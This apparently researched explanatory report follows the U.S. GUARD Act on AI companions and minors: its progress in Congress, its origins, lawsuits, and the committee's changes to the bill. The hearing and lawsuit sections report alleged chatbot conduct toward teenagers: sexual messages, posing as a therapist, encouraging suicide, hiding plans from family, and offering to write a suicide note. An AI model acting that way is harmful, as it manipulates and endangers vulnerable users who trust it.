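# The GUARD Act on AI chatbots and minors: its path through Congress since October 2025

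## What is the GUARD Act, and what must happen for it to become law?

The GUARD Act (Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act), S. 3062, is a U.S. Senate bill that would keep people under 18 from using AI companions, which are chatbots that simulate a personal or emotional relationship with the user. Under the version that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *GUARD Act* (2025), companies offering AI companions would have to verify that each user is an adult and block anyone who is not. Other parts of the bill apply to AI chatbots in general, defined as software that takes open-ended input and gives responses its makers have not fully determined in advance, excluding narrow single-purpose tools. Every public chatbot would have to state at the start of each conversation that it is an AI system, and none could claim to be a licensed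 therapist, doctor or lawyer. The bill would also make it a federal offense to offer a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or induces them to suicide, self-injury or violence, with a maximum fine of $250,000 per offense.

As far as public records and press reports show, the bill is still waiting for a vote of the full Senate on 6 December 2026. The Judiciary Committee approved it 22–0 on 30 April, and on 11 May it went onto the Senate calendar, the list of bills the full Senate may take up. Seven weeks later, *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), a critique from the Washington think tank ITIF, described it as awaiting a Senate vote. On 17 November, Mollenkamp's *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (2026), in the newspaper Roll Call, covered child-safety measures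 that senators hoped to attach to the annual defense policy bill. The article mentions a different bill, on victims' right to sue online platforms, but not the GUARD Act. That omission proves little by itself, but no report of a Senate vote on S. 3062 has come to light. The current Congress, the 119th, ends in four weeks, on 3 January 2027.

### From introduction to signature

A Senate bill begins when a senator files it and the Senate gives it a number. Other senators can sign on as cosponsors then or later, which publicly shows their support but has no procedural force. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced S. 3062 on 28 October 2025. The text as filed, U.S. Senate's *S. 3062* (2025), lists five other senators: Richard Blumenthal, Katie Britt, Mark Warner, Chris Murphy and Mark Kelly. The record of the later committee version, U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026), lists nineteen cosponsors,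 thirteen Democrats and six Republicans, under the same October date, although fourteen of them joined after the bill was introduced.

The Senate then refers the bill to the committee that handles its subject. S. 3062, which would add a chapter on artificial intelligence to title 18, the federal criminal code, went to the Judiciary Committee. The phrase "read twice and referred" in the record of almost every Senate bill is a formality. Senate practice calls for three readings, with the third just before the vote on passage. Many bills get no further than referral, because the committee's chair decides which ones to bring up.

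If the chair brings a bill up, the committee holds a markup, a meeting at which members propose amendments and vote on whether to send the bill to the full Senate. At its markup on 30 April 2026, the Judiciary Committee replaced the whole text of Hawley's bill using an "amendment in the nature of a substitute". This kind of amendment strikes everything after the opening words ("Be it enacted...") and inserts new text under the same bill number. In the record, "ordered to be reported" means that the committee voted to approve the bill.

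Reporting is the paperwork that follows. Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chairs the committee, reported S. 3062 on 11 May "without written report", meaning without the document that explains a bill's provisions and usually what they would cost. The Senate can pass the bill without one, but senators now and judges later have less guidance where the wording is unclear.

The committee's new text also remains a recommendation until the full Senate adopts it, so the reported bill contains both versions. The original, which the committee wants struck out, comes first and has "of 2025" in its title, while the new text has "of 2026". Someone who reads only the first version will miss the committee's changes, including an increase in fines from $100,000 to $250,000.

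Once a committee reports a bill, it goes onto the Senate's Legislative Calendar under General Orders, where S. 3062 is No. 406. The number marks the bill's place on the list but doesn't set a date for a vote. In practice the majority leader, John Thune, decides what the Senate takes up, so Hawley demanded that Thune bring the bill to the floor at once, according to Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act*. A bill can wait months for a vote. Another Judiciary Committee bill, S. 2544, became No. 317 on 9 February 2026 and still had not had a Senate vote by June, according to Bill Sponsor (2025).

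A bill on the Senate calendar can pass in two ways. The quicker is unanimous consent, in which a senator asks that the bill pass and, if nobody objects, it passes without a recorded vote, sometimes within minutes. A single objection blocks this. The committee's vote for the bill was unanimous, but any of the 78 senators who do not sit on the committee could still object.

The slower route takes floor time. The Senate has no general limit on debate, so opponents can hold up a bill by refusing to end debate. A vote to limit debate, called cloture, normally needs 60 of the 100 senators. The leader may have to win cloture twice, first on the motion to take up the bill and then on the bill itself, and each round can take days. The bill then needs only a simple majority to pass. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, summarizes the rule as 60 votes to pass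 most legislation, which is right in effect because without 60 votes the majority may never get to vote on the bill. Hawley and his nineteen cosponsors make up a third of the 60.

The House of Representatives must then pass identical text. House bills also go through committee, but a determined majority can pass a bill on the House floor, and no single member can block it. For measures with broad support, the House often suspends its rules, which limits debate to forty minutes, bars floor amendments and requires a two-thirds vote to pass. If the House changes the text, the bill goes back to the Senate, which can accept the change or propose another. The two chambers can also appoint a conference committee to negotiate a single text, which both must then vote on.

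Supporters of a bill often file a matching bill in the other chamber, called a companion bill, so that committees there can start work early. (The term is unrelated to AI companions.) The GUARD Act's companion bill in the House is H.R. 8623. Congress Docket's *GUARD Act* (2026), a tracker page, shows that its sponsors introduced it on 30 April 2026, the day of the Senate markup, and that it went to the House committees on the Judiciary and on Energy and Commerce. As of early June, the page showed no further action. A companion bill does not replace any of the later steps, so if each chamber passed its own bill, one chamber would still have to pass the other's.

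Finally, the president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If the president does nothing, the bill becomes law unless Congress has adjourned for good in the meantime, in which case it fails. This is called a pocket veto. Even if Congress sits until its last day, the president could pocket veto a bill that reaches the White House after about 22 December. The president can also sign the bill within the ten days, even if the Congress that passed it has ended. The GUARD Act's requirements would take effect 180 days after enactment.

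Both chambers must pass a bill within the same two-year Congress. Bills carry over from the first year to the second, so a bill from October 2025 is still pending in December 2026, but they do not carry over into the next Congress. If Congress passes neither S. 3062 nor H.R. 8623 by 3 January 2027, both expire, and the committee's approval lapses with them. Hawley could reintroduce the same text in the 120th Congress, but it would have a new number and start again at referral. It would also lose at least one cosponsor, Richard Durbin of Illinois, who, as Mollenkamp notes, is retiring in January.

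As a shortcut, Congress can put the text of a stalled bill into another bill that is advancing. The text becomes law if that bill does.

So far the formal record of S. 3062 is short:

| Date | Formal action |
|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Senator Hawley introduces the bill; the Senate reads it twice and refers it to the Committee on the Judiciary |
| 30 April 2026 | The committee orders the bill reported favorably, with an amendment in the nature of a substitute |
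| 11 May 2026 | Senator Grassley reports the bill with that amendment, without a written report |
| 11 May 2026 | The bill goes onto the Senate Legislative Calendar under General Orders as No. 406 |
| After 11 May 2026 | No further formal action known |

The tracker page wtfvote.us' *GUARD Act* (2025) lists all four of these actions, and the U.S. Senate record confirms the introduction, the reporting date and the calendar number. The last row is less certain because the tracker's list ends in mid-June 2026. For the months since then, the row is based only on the absence of any news of a vote.

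### Other bills called the GUARD Act

Several bills in the 119th Congress share the short title "GUARD Act." Two of them, both about financial fraud against older people rather than chatbots, have moved at about the same pace as Hawley's bill.

The Senate one is S. 2544, the *Guarding Unprotected Aging Retirees from Deception Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which Britt introduced on 30 July 2025. It would let state, local and tribal police spend certain federal grants on investigating elder fraud and "pig butchering", a scam in which the fraudster befriends a victim online and then steers them into a fake investment. It would also clarify that federal agencies may help those police forces trace payments over blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies. The two Senate bills are easy to confuse in a list of actions because both went through the Judiciary Committee, Grassley reported both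 without a written report, and both are on the Senate calendar. Britt, Kirsten Gillibrand, James Lankford and Christopher Coons have each sponsored or cosponsored both. The bills can be told apart by their calendar numbers, which are 317 for the fraud bill and 406 for the chatbot bill.

The House fraud bill, also called the GUARD Act, is H.R. 2978, from Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 52–0 on 13 May 2026, thirteen days after the Senate Judiciary Committee voted unanimously for S. 3062 and two days after S. 3062 reached the Senate calendar. A search for news of a unanimous committee vote on the GUARD Act that spring will therefore turn up votes on two unrelated bills. The press release from the Office of Rep. Nunn, *Nunn bills to protect retirees from fraud, combat AI threats* (2026), makes them easier to confuse, because its title covers more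 than one bill and mentions AI alongside fraud. In the release, Nunn presents the GUARD Act as a way to help police recover stolen money. The release also cites an FBI figure of $96 million that Iowans lost to fraud in 2025.

It is unclear whether H.R. 2978 has since passed the House. Bill Sponsor's *GUARD Act* (2025), which has the same title as the site's page on the chatbot bill, showed no House vote when the site updated it on 5 June. PRIA, another legislative tracker, marks the bill as having passed the House and counts 414 votes in favor and 7 against across all roll calls. The House may have voted after 5 June. A headline saying that the House has passed the GUARD Act may well be about H.R. 2978, whose passage would not bring Hawley's bill any closer to becoming law.

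Another bill with the same short name, S. 851, deals with a third subject. The U.S. Congress' *GUARD Act* gives its full name as the Guaranteeing Unalienable and Anatomical Rights for Dependents Act. It would cut off federal child-abuse prevention grants to states that discriminate against parents who oppose gender-transition treatment, or a change of clothing or social role, for their child. Its House counterpart, H.R. 1866, has the same wording. At least one news outlet has confused this bill with the chatbot bill. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Senators introduce bill to ban AI chatbots for minors* describes Hawley's proposal correctly but gives it the full name of S. 851.

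There is at least one more, H.R. 4080, which wtfvote.us' *GUARD Act* (2025) lists as a 79 percent match for Britt's fraud bill. The same page lists S. 851 as a 70 percent match, so its scores are a poor guide to what a bill is about. The bill number is a safer check than these scores or a sponsor's name. For example, Solender reported in September 2026 that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on "their bill", but this was S. 2938, a separate bill that would set up a federal program to assess and monitor AI systems.

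## Why did five senators introduce the bill in October 2025?

The senators introduced the GUARD Act six weeks after Hawley chaired a hearing at which three parents blamed AI chatbots for their sons' self-harm or suicide. He and Blumenthal had already been working on a broad framework for overseeing AI, but Blumenthal told the parents that what they were describing "demands action on its own as a separate issue." The two senators then put forward the GUARD Act as a narrower bill.

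### The September hearing

The Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism met on 16 September 2025. The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), records sworn testimony from the three parents and two experts: Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, and Mitch Prinstein, chief of psychology at the American Psychological Association. Hawley had also invited technology companies and asked Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to come or send someone, but none of them came.

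The first parent, a mother from East Texas, testified as Jane Doe. In 2023, her son, who has autism, downloaded Character.AI, an app for chatting with AI characters that Apple's app store then rated for ages 12 and up. Within months, she said, he was having daily panic attacks, had lost 20 pounds and was cutting himself. On his phone she found sexual messages from the characters, messages blaming his parents for his self-harm, and one that called killing them an understandable response to limits on his screen time. By the time of the hearing, he had spent six months in residential treatment. Hawley emphasized that the family had used parental controls and screen-time limits, because people often respond to complaints like hers by telling parents to supervise their children better.

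Megan Garcia, a lawyer from Orlando, spoke about her son Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide in 2024 at age 14. She said that chatbots on Character.AI had drawn him into sexual role play and posed as romantic partners and as a licensed psychotherapist. She said the chatbot never told him to seek human help when he confided suicidal thoughts. On his last night, he asked the chatbot what would happen if he "came home" to it right then, and it urged him to do so.

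Matthew Raine's son Adam died in April 2025, aged 16. Adam had started using OpenAI's ChatGPT for homework, and his parents thought of it as a study tool. According to Raine, over about six months the chatbot mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. It discouraged him from letting his family discover his plans and offered to write a suicide note. Senator Amy Klobuchar, citing Raine's written testimony, noted that ChatGPT had also referred Adam to a suicide hotline several times. The conversations continued when he ignored the referrals.

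The parents' complaints concerned Character.AI, Google and OpenAI. Torney also raised concerns about Meta, whose chatbot his organization had tested using accounts on which testers posed as 14-year-olds. Even when the testers made obvious references to suicide, he said, only about one conversation in five led to appropriate help.

Britt then asked each witness to name one thing that companies or Congress should do. Torney wanted "robust age assurance and no AI companions for minors," which is close to what the bill later proposed. Garcia also wanted age verification to keep under-18s away from chatbots. Prinstein asked for frequent reminders that a chatbot is not human and for a ban on chatbots calling themselves therapists, and the bill took up both ideas. The introduced text does not include Doe's main request, which was safety testing before a product goes on sale. Raine considered parental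 controls a bare minimum. He wanted companies to stop their chatbots from holding conversations like the ones ChatGPT had with his son at all, and said he would not want one to talk to a 20-year-old that way.

The senators had other options. Richard Durbin, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, favored making AI companies pay for harm their systems cause, and described his AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue them in federal court. Blumenthal said chatbot rules could be added to the Kids Online Safety Act, a social media bill he sponsors with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican.

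Two days after the hearing, Hawley demanded internal documents on chatbot policy from Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap. His letters cited the parents' testimony, according to his office's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025). In its *Statement on the GUARD Act* (2025), the child-safety group Fairplay praised Hawley for the hearing, the investigation and the bill.

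### The Garcia and Raine lawsuits

Garcia and Raine were both suing when they testified. Their accounts draw on chat logs, some of which senators displayed or quoted, but a log alone cannot prove that a chatbot caused a death or that its maker is legally responsible. No known court ruling has decided either question in the two cases.

Garcia sued Character Technologies (the company behind Character.AI), its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google in federal court in Florida in October 2024. The Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reported that Google was sued because of its ties to the start-up, whose founders it hired in 2024. The claims in this and similar suits included negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices and product liability, according to Fortune (2026).

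On the day Garcia sued, Character.AI introduced changes to its app meant to block sexual conversations with minors, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. Garcia told the senators that the defense had argued in court that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' messages, and that the judge had rejected this argument "so far." She also said that the company had refused to show her Sewell's last messages, saying they were trade secrets.

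In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the suit, giving the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or show good cause to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). That period ended in early April with no reported reopening. The companies did not disclose the terms, and Fortune noted that the filings contain no admission of liability. The companies also agreed to settle suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. Doe had sued the same defendants, so her suit may be one of the Texas cases.

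Raine and his wife, Maria, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025, and the case is still open. They allege, among other things, that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing for GPT-4o, the model Adam used, into one week to beat competitors to market. Raine testified that on the day they sued, OpenAI acknowledged flaws in its systems and promised improvements, but wanted 120 days to make them. By late October, the company had changed ChatGPT's default model with advice from mental-health professionals.

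On 3 February 2026 a California judge grouped the Raine case with eleven other suits over ChatGPT so that one judge could manage them all. OpenAI supported the grouping, but Raine opposed it. The order, the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), found only that the cases were complex and suitable for joint handling. It also paused them until a judge took charge of the group, which helps explain why the Raine case, filed in August 2025, has moved so slowly.

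In August 2026 Ethan Schulman, the judge handling the group of lawsuits, appointed lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, reported on 18 October that lawyers expected four new suits to join the group. Eight state attorneys general had also just sued OpenAI separately, accusing it of making unfounded claims about safety. Complaints have now spread well beyond the families who testified, though these newer allegations are also unproven.

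### Meta's rules, the federal inquiry and the survey figures

The Senate was already angry with Meta when it heard the parents' stories. In April 2025 Blackburn and Blumenthal had written to the company about a Wall Street Journal report that its chatbots held sexual conversations with minors. Blackburn told the hearing that a Meta spokesperson had dismissed the scenario as "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical." In August Reuters reported on an internal Meta document that allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages.

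The reports about Meta's chatbot rules influenced the bill's sponsors more directly than most other news that summer. Klobuchar said at the hearing that she and other senators of both parties had written to Meta about the rules. Britt also raised the reports of "sensual" chats there, calling the practice "sick and twisted," according to the Alabama Political Reporter's *Sen. Britt discusses dangers of AI chatbots in Senate Judiciary Subcommittee* (2025). She used the word "sensual" again in October to explain why she was sponsoring the GUARD Act. The reports also weakened the argument that harmful chats were accidents that better filters would prevent, since Meta's own rules permitted some of them.

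Days before the hearing, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, had ordered seven chatbot providers to explain how they build, test, monetize and safeguard their products. The seven included Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI, Character.AI, Snap and xAI, according to Tech Policy Press (2025). The inquiry is less clearly connected to the bill, because none of the five sponsors mentioned it in their statements on introducing the GUARD Act. However, Character.AI cited questions from regulators when it restricted teenagers' access.

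The sponsors relied more heavily on survey figures, especially one from Common Sense Media. In spring 2025 it surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, and 72 percent of them had used an AI companion at least once. About a third had used one for social interaction or relationships, a category that includes romance, emotional support, role-playing and conversation practice. PYMNTS's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Targets Minors’ Access to AI ‘Companions’* (2025) also reports that around a third of companion users had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did, and that around a third had discussed something important with a companion instead of a person.

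Politicians made these numbers sound worse. Hawley said that more than 70 percent of American children "are now using these AI products," but the survey covered teenagers, and its 72 percent includes anyone who had tried a companion once. Murphy said that nearly 70 percent of teenagers were turning to chatbots "as a substitute for friendship." If he was using the same survey, the closest figure is the one-third who had used companions socially, many of whom may also have had plenty of friends. At the hearing, Torney said that 37 percent of parents knew their children were using AI, and Britt repeated the figure as though it were about companions.

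A third of American teenagers is still millions of people, so the concern isn't baseless despite the exaggeration. But the survey measured teenagers' use of companions, so it can't show how often companions harm them. Prinstein told the senators that the quality of adolescents' friendships predicts their health and even their mortality decades later, and he worried that time with chatbots would displace those friendships. When Britt asked about long-term effects, he said researchers needed to do far more work, "because of course, AI just started."

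On 27 October, the day before the senators introduced the bill, OpenAI published an estimate that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations containing explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The estimate covers adults as well as minors. It shows roughly how often such conversations occur, but not how often ChatGPT handles them badly or how many of these people would have been suicidal without using ChatGPT.

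### The introduction on 28 October

Senator Josh Hawley announced the bill at a news conference with parents and advocates present. The accompanying press release, *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025), described children who had died or harmed themselves "at the direct prompting of AI chatbots." The release presents the parents' allegation as fact.

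The "five senators" are Hawley, Blumenthal, Britt, Warner and Murphy, the five whose statements appear in the release. Mark Kelly was also a cosponsor from the first day, but Hawley's office later counted him among the bill's additional supporters in *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors* (2025).

The five senators gave somewhat different reasons. Hawley spoke of a moral duty to set "bright-line rules" and accused chatbots of using fake empathy to build relationships with children. The Washington Times (2025) reported that he called the bill "very simple" at the news conference and summed it up as a rule against targeting companion chatbots at children. The bill would also require adults to prove their age. Blumenthal mainly argued that technology companies had put profit ahead of children so consistently that nobody should trust them to police themselves.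 Britt called the bill a "critical first step." Murphy warned that companion chatbots were isolating teenagers and said companies were resisting regulation because addicted users are profitable. Warner, whose statement was the mildest, said that Congress and the industry couldn't wait for more deaths and that the bill would set clear guardrails.

The introduced bill makes this case in its formal findings. In the copy on Bill Sponsor, the findings state that chatbots can manipulate minors' emotions and expose them to grooming, addiction and self-harm, but they cite no studies or figures. They also call protecting children from such chatbots "a compelling governmental interest." Courts use this language when deciding whether the government may restrict speech, so the drafters evidently expected a First Amendment challenge. Garcia had warned the senators in September that companies would keep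 making First Amendment arguments.

Hawley and Blumenthal were a useful pair because the Senate's voting rules meant that the bill would need support from both parties. Hawley is a conservative Republican whose party holds the Senate majority, and Blumenthal is a Democrat who has worked on children's online safety for years. Both men, like Britt, also sat on the Judiciary Committee, which would consider the bill first.

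Bipartisan support was not enough to pass an earlier bill, the Kids Online Safety Act. It had a Republican and a Democratic sponsor, and it passed the Senate 91–3 in 2024, but it failed in the House, where, according to Blumenthal, the technology industry blocked it. The GUARD Act's sponsors also started with bipartisan support in the Senate but had not yet shown that they could get the bill through the House.

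### Character.AI's limits on teenagers

On 29 October, the day after the news conference, Character.AI announced that it would ban under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters. The ban would take full effect by 25 November, and until then teenagers could chat for at most two hours a day, according to IBTimes UK's *Character.AI Bans Teen Chats with Chatbots*. They would still be able to make videos, comics and broadcasts with the characters. The ban affected about 10 percent of the app's 20 million users, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported.

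Character.AI said it decided to ban children from talking to its chatbots because of news reports, questions from regulators, and advice from safety experts and parents. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) attributed the decision to growing pressure from lawmakers and many lawsuits. The GUARD Act was part of that pressure, and the announcement came very soon after the bill, but the company had probably started planning such a large change to its product earlier.

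Character.AI came close to conceding the senators' argument in one of its reasons. The company said regulators and news reports had raised the question of how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly." If the conversations themselves are the problem, better filters won't solve it, which makes keeping minors out easier to defend. The company's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said he hoped the decision would set a higher standard for other companies.

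Child-safety advocates welcomed Character.AI's new age limits, but the announcement immediately raised questions about how the company would tell who was under 18, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). The GUARD Act would have to solve the same problem for every company that offers companions. The limits were also voluntary and did not cover ChatGPT or Meta's chatbots. Blumenthal still thought legislation was necessary. At a press conference on 17 November, eight days before the company's deadline, he said that "the time for trusting Big Tech to impose voluntary safeguards is over," as Inside Investigator reported.

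## What would the bill require, and what did the committee change?

On 30 April 2026 the Judiciary Committee kept the bill's main parts: the age checks, the ban on minors' use of AI companions, the notices to users and the two criminal offenses. But it narrowed the requirement for accounts and age checks, which would have affected the most people, from all AI chatbots to AI companions only.

The reported bill, in the copy on Bill Sponsor, prints both texts in full. They differ mainly in these ways:

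| Subject | Introduced text (October 2025) | Amended text (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs an account and an age check | Users of any AI chatbot | Users of AI companions |
| What makes a chatbot an AI companion | Its design: it gives human-like responses and encourages or facilitates simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy | Its behavior: it simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction, and also shows attachment, takes part in emotional disclosures or keeps up a persona |
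| Companies covered | Anyone who owns, operates or otherwise makes a chatbot available in the United States | Anyone who makes a chatbot publicly available to consumers |
| Proof of age | Government ID or another reliable, commercially reasonable method | Also names age data from banks, operating systems and app stores |
| "Not human" notice | At the start of a conversation and every 30 minutes | At the start only |
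| Conduct the criminal offenses cover | Designing, developing or making available a chatbot | Making a chatbot publicly available |
| Sexual-content offense | The chatbot "poses a risk" of getting minors to take part in sexual conduct | The chatbot itself engages minors in sexual conduct, or erotically describes or shows it to them |
| Violence offense | The chatbot encourages suicide, self-injury or violence by anyone | The chatbot induces minors to suicide, self-injury or violence |
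| Maximum criminal fine and civil penalty | $100,000 each | $250,000 each |
| Attorney General's powers | Subpoenas, and any regulations needed to carry out the act | No subpoena clause, and narrower power to make regulations |
| If a court strikes down one part | No provision | The rest of the act survives |

Several news reports published after the vote described the bill's original text, which the committee had just replaced. Roll Call explained that the committee adopted the amendment during the markup but that its text was released only afterwards. In an early version of Roll Call's *Ban on kids' companion chatbots advanced by Senate committee*, Mollenkamp reported that chatbot providers in general would have to verify users' ages. The updated version limits this requirement to companion chatbots.

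Other outlets still reported the old details. The education news site K-12 Dive, the San Mateo Daily Journal and The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* all reported a maximum fine of $100,000. K-12 Dive and Medill News Service, which Northwestern University's journalism school runs, reported that all chatbots would have to check ages. eWeek's *Senate Panel Votes 22-0 to Restrict AI Chatbots for Children* still listed designing and developing a chatbot among the offenses. The higher fines were already in Hawley's draft for the committee, the U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), which matches the reported version apart from small corrections to wording and a cross-reference.

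### Which chatbots are AI companions?

Both texts define an AI chatbot broadly and exclude a tool only if it meets two conditions. Its responses must be "limited to contextualized replies", a phrase neither text explains, and it must be unable to respond on topics outside a narrow purpose. The exclusion therefore probably doesn't cover software that users can get to discuss football or homework, even if the company intended it only for tracking parcels.

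The introduced bill defined an AI companion as a chatbot that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is designed to "encourage or facilitate" simulated interpersonal or emotional interaction, friendship, companionship or therapeutic communication. Nearly every modern chatbot meets the first condition, so the definition depended on the second. That condition is also easy to meet for software that people talk to in ordinary language, because almost any friendly conversation simulates interpersonal interaction to some degree.

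The amended text sets a higher one. A companion must simulate "a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction" with the user, and it must also do at least one of the following:

- respond persistently in ways that suggest affection for the user or attachment to the user;
- take part in interactions in which the user makes emotional disclosures;
- keep up a persistent identity, persona or character while presenting itself as a sentient being, a fictional character or a "social entity".

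The amended definition is narrower overall, and even the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that opposes the bill, agrees. But it could reach further in one respect, because it depends on how a chatbot behaves rather than what it was designed to do. Under the introduced text, a company that never meant to build a companion could have pointed to its chatbot's design. That defense is weaker under the amended text if the chatbot forms something like a relationship with users.

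The grammar also leaves unclear whether "sustained" describes only "interpersonal relationship" or "emotional interaction" as well. One sympathetic exchange would not make a chatbot a companion if the word describes both, but it might if the word describes only the relationship. The amended text does not define "sustained", "emotional disclosures" or "social entity", so regulators and courts would have to decide what they mean.

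The committee also changed which companies the bill covers. The introduced text covered anyone who owned or operated a chatbot used in the United States. The amended text covers only companies that make a chatbot "publicly available to end consumers". That would exclude a chatbot that a firm provides only to its own staff, and probably one that a school district licenses for its pupils. When one company builds an AI model and another puts it into a consumer app, the app company is covered, but the model's maker may not be unless it also offers a chatbot to the public.

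### Accounts, age checks and the ban

Under the introduced text, nobody could have used an AI chatbot without an account. On the day the law took effect, companies would have had to freeze all existing accounts and restore each one only after checking the user's age. The amended text keeps this procedure but applies it only to AI companions. A companion company would have to:

1. require every user to have an account;
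2. freeze the accounts that exist on the effective date;
3. unfreeze an account only after verifying that its user is an adult;
4. verify that each new user is an adult when that person creates an account;
5. re-verify accounts periodically.

Neither text specifies how often companies must repeat the checks. The bill does not require one for every conversation, although The Record reported that users would have to produce identification or similar data "every time they talk to an AI companion". A company could presumably repeat the checks once a year or less often, unless regulations or a court required more frequent ones.

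The age checks also have a different purpose in the two versions. The introduced version required sorting all chatbot users into adults and minors, since minors could keep using chatbots that were not companions. In the amended version, the check only has to establish that someone is an adult. Adults who cannot or will not prove their age would lose access to companion chatbots, as minors would.

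Under both texts, a company cannot verify age by having a user tick a box or type in a birth date, which is the usual method on the internet. Nor can it treat someone as an adult because that person shares an internet connection or device with an adult. The introduced text allowed a government-issued ID or any other "commercially reasonable method" that was reliable and accurate. The amended text keeps a similar catch-all and adds that a company could rely on age information from a user's bank, the account on a phone's or computer's operating system, or an app store. That information must come from identification the user has already given to the provider. Having a credit card would not by itself be enough.

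With these additions, someone whose phone account already holds a verified age might not have to show the chatbot company an ID. EFF objects that the new methods still depend on a user's real-world identity. That is true of the methods the bill names, but the catch-all does not mention identity. It might allow a company to estimate age from a face scan, for example, if the estimate could establish "with reasonable certainty" that the user was an adult. A scan would be less reliable for a 19-year-old than for a 50-year-old, and the bill sets no maximum error rate.

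The committee also deleted a less noticeable requirement that may matter as much to users. The introduced bill would have made each user go through every age-verification measure a company used, so a company that accepted both IDs and bank data would apparently have had to ask everyone for both. Without that requirement, companies could let users choose.

Companies could hire outside firms to do the age checks but would remain liable for mistakes. The amended text bars firms based in, incorporated in or closely affiliated with a "covered nation", a term in defense law that covers China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It also makes the outside firms follow the bill's data rules. They and the companion companies could collect only the minimum data they needed, would have to encrypt it in transit, and could keep it no longer than "reasonably necessary". None of them could sell the data or share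 it with anyone else. The ban on sharing appears to conflict with the permission to use outside firms, because a checking firm and a companion company normally have to exchange some information. The most likely reading is that the firm may report whether a user is an adult but may not pass on the underlying ID.

The ban is one sentence long and almost the same in both texts. If the age check determines that a user is a minor, the company must bar that user from its AI companions. The ban applies equally to 8-year-olds and 17-year-olds, and, as ITIF pointed out, a parent cannot consent on a child's behalf. Because the duty depends on the result of the check, a company has not obviously broken the ban if a 16-year-old gets through a reasonable process with an older brother's ID. Prosecutors could still argue that the process was not reasonable.

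### What chatbots would have to tell users

The disclosure rules cover all AI chatbots, and the committee did not narrow them to companions. Supporters sometimes describe the rules too narrowly. Senator Blumenthal's office and the advocacy group Tech Oversight (2026) both wrote in summaries that AI companions must disclose that they are not human. The Record made the same mistake and later published a correction.

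Besides showing a notice at the start of each conversation, companies would have to program their chatbots not to claim to be human or answer deceptively when a user asks. The introduced text also required a reminder every 30 minutes, which the amended text drops. This weakens the bill's response to the problem that worried the parents at the September 2025 hearing, long conversations in which a teenager comes to treat a chatbot as a friend, although under-18s would no longer have access to companions anyway.

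Both texts would require chatbots to state at the start of a conversation, and again at "reasonably regular intervals", that they offer no services in medicine, law, finance or psychology, and that anyone who needs advice of that kind should go to someone licensed to give it. The rule against posing as a licensed professional covers both direct and indirect claims, protects adults as well as minors, and has no exception for fiction. A role-play app that offers adults a doctor character might break the rule, depending on whether a court thinks the chatbot is representing itself as a doctor or only playing one.

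### The two criminal offenses

Both offenses apply to all AI chatbots, including those not required to check ages. Each requires that a person act "knowing or with reckless disregard". In criminal law, recklessness generally means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so a company that failed to notice a problem would not be guilty. The only punishment is a fine.

The committee rewrote the sexual-content offense more thoroughly than the other. The introduced bill would have made it a crime to offer a chatbot while knowing or recklessly disregarding that it "poses a risk" of soliciting, encouraging or inducing minors to take part in, describe or simulate sexual conduct, or to make sexual images. Any chatbot that can write freely carries some risk of this, and most companies know it. Under the amended text, prosecutors would instead have to show that the chatbot actually engages minors in sexually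 explicit conduct, or erotically describes or simulates it to them, and that the company knew this or recklessly disregarded it. Roll Call described the change as a softening.

The new wording is also broader in one way, because it covers what a chatbot itself does and not only what it might get a minor to do. A chatbot that writes an erotic scene for a 15-year-old could fall under it without asking the child for anything. The new offense also covers showing minors certain erotic material based on sexual images, including obscene drawings of child sexual abuse. The word "erotically" probably protects factual answers to a teenager's questions about sex or contraception, but the bill does not define it.

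The introduced bill's violence offense covered chatbots that encourage, promote or coerce suicide, self-injury or imminent violence, whatever the user's age. The committee's version covers only chatbots that solicit, induce or coerce minors. It also adds homicide to the list of acts and limits the other violence to "unlawful" acts, which would exclude self-defense.

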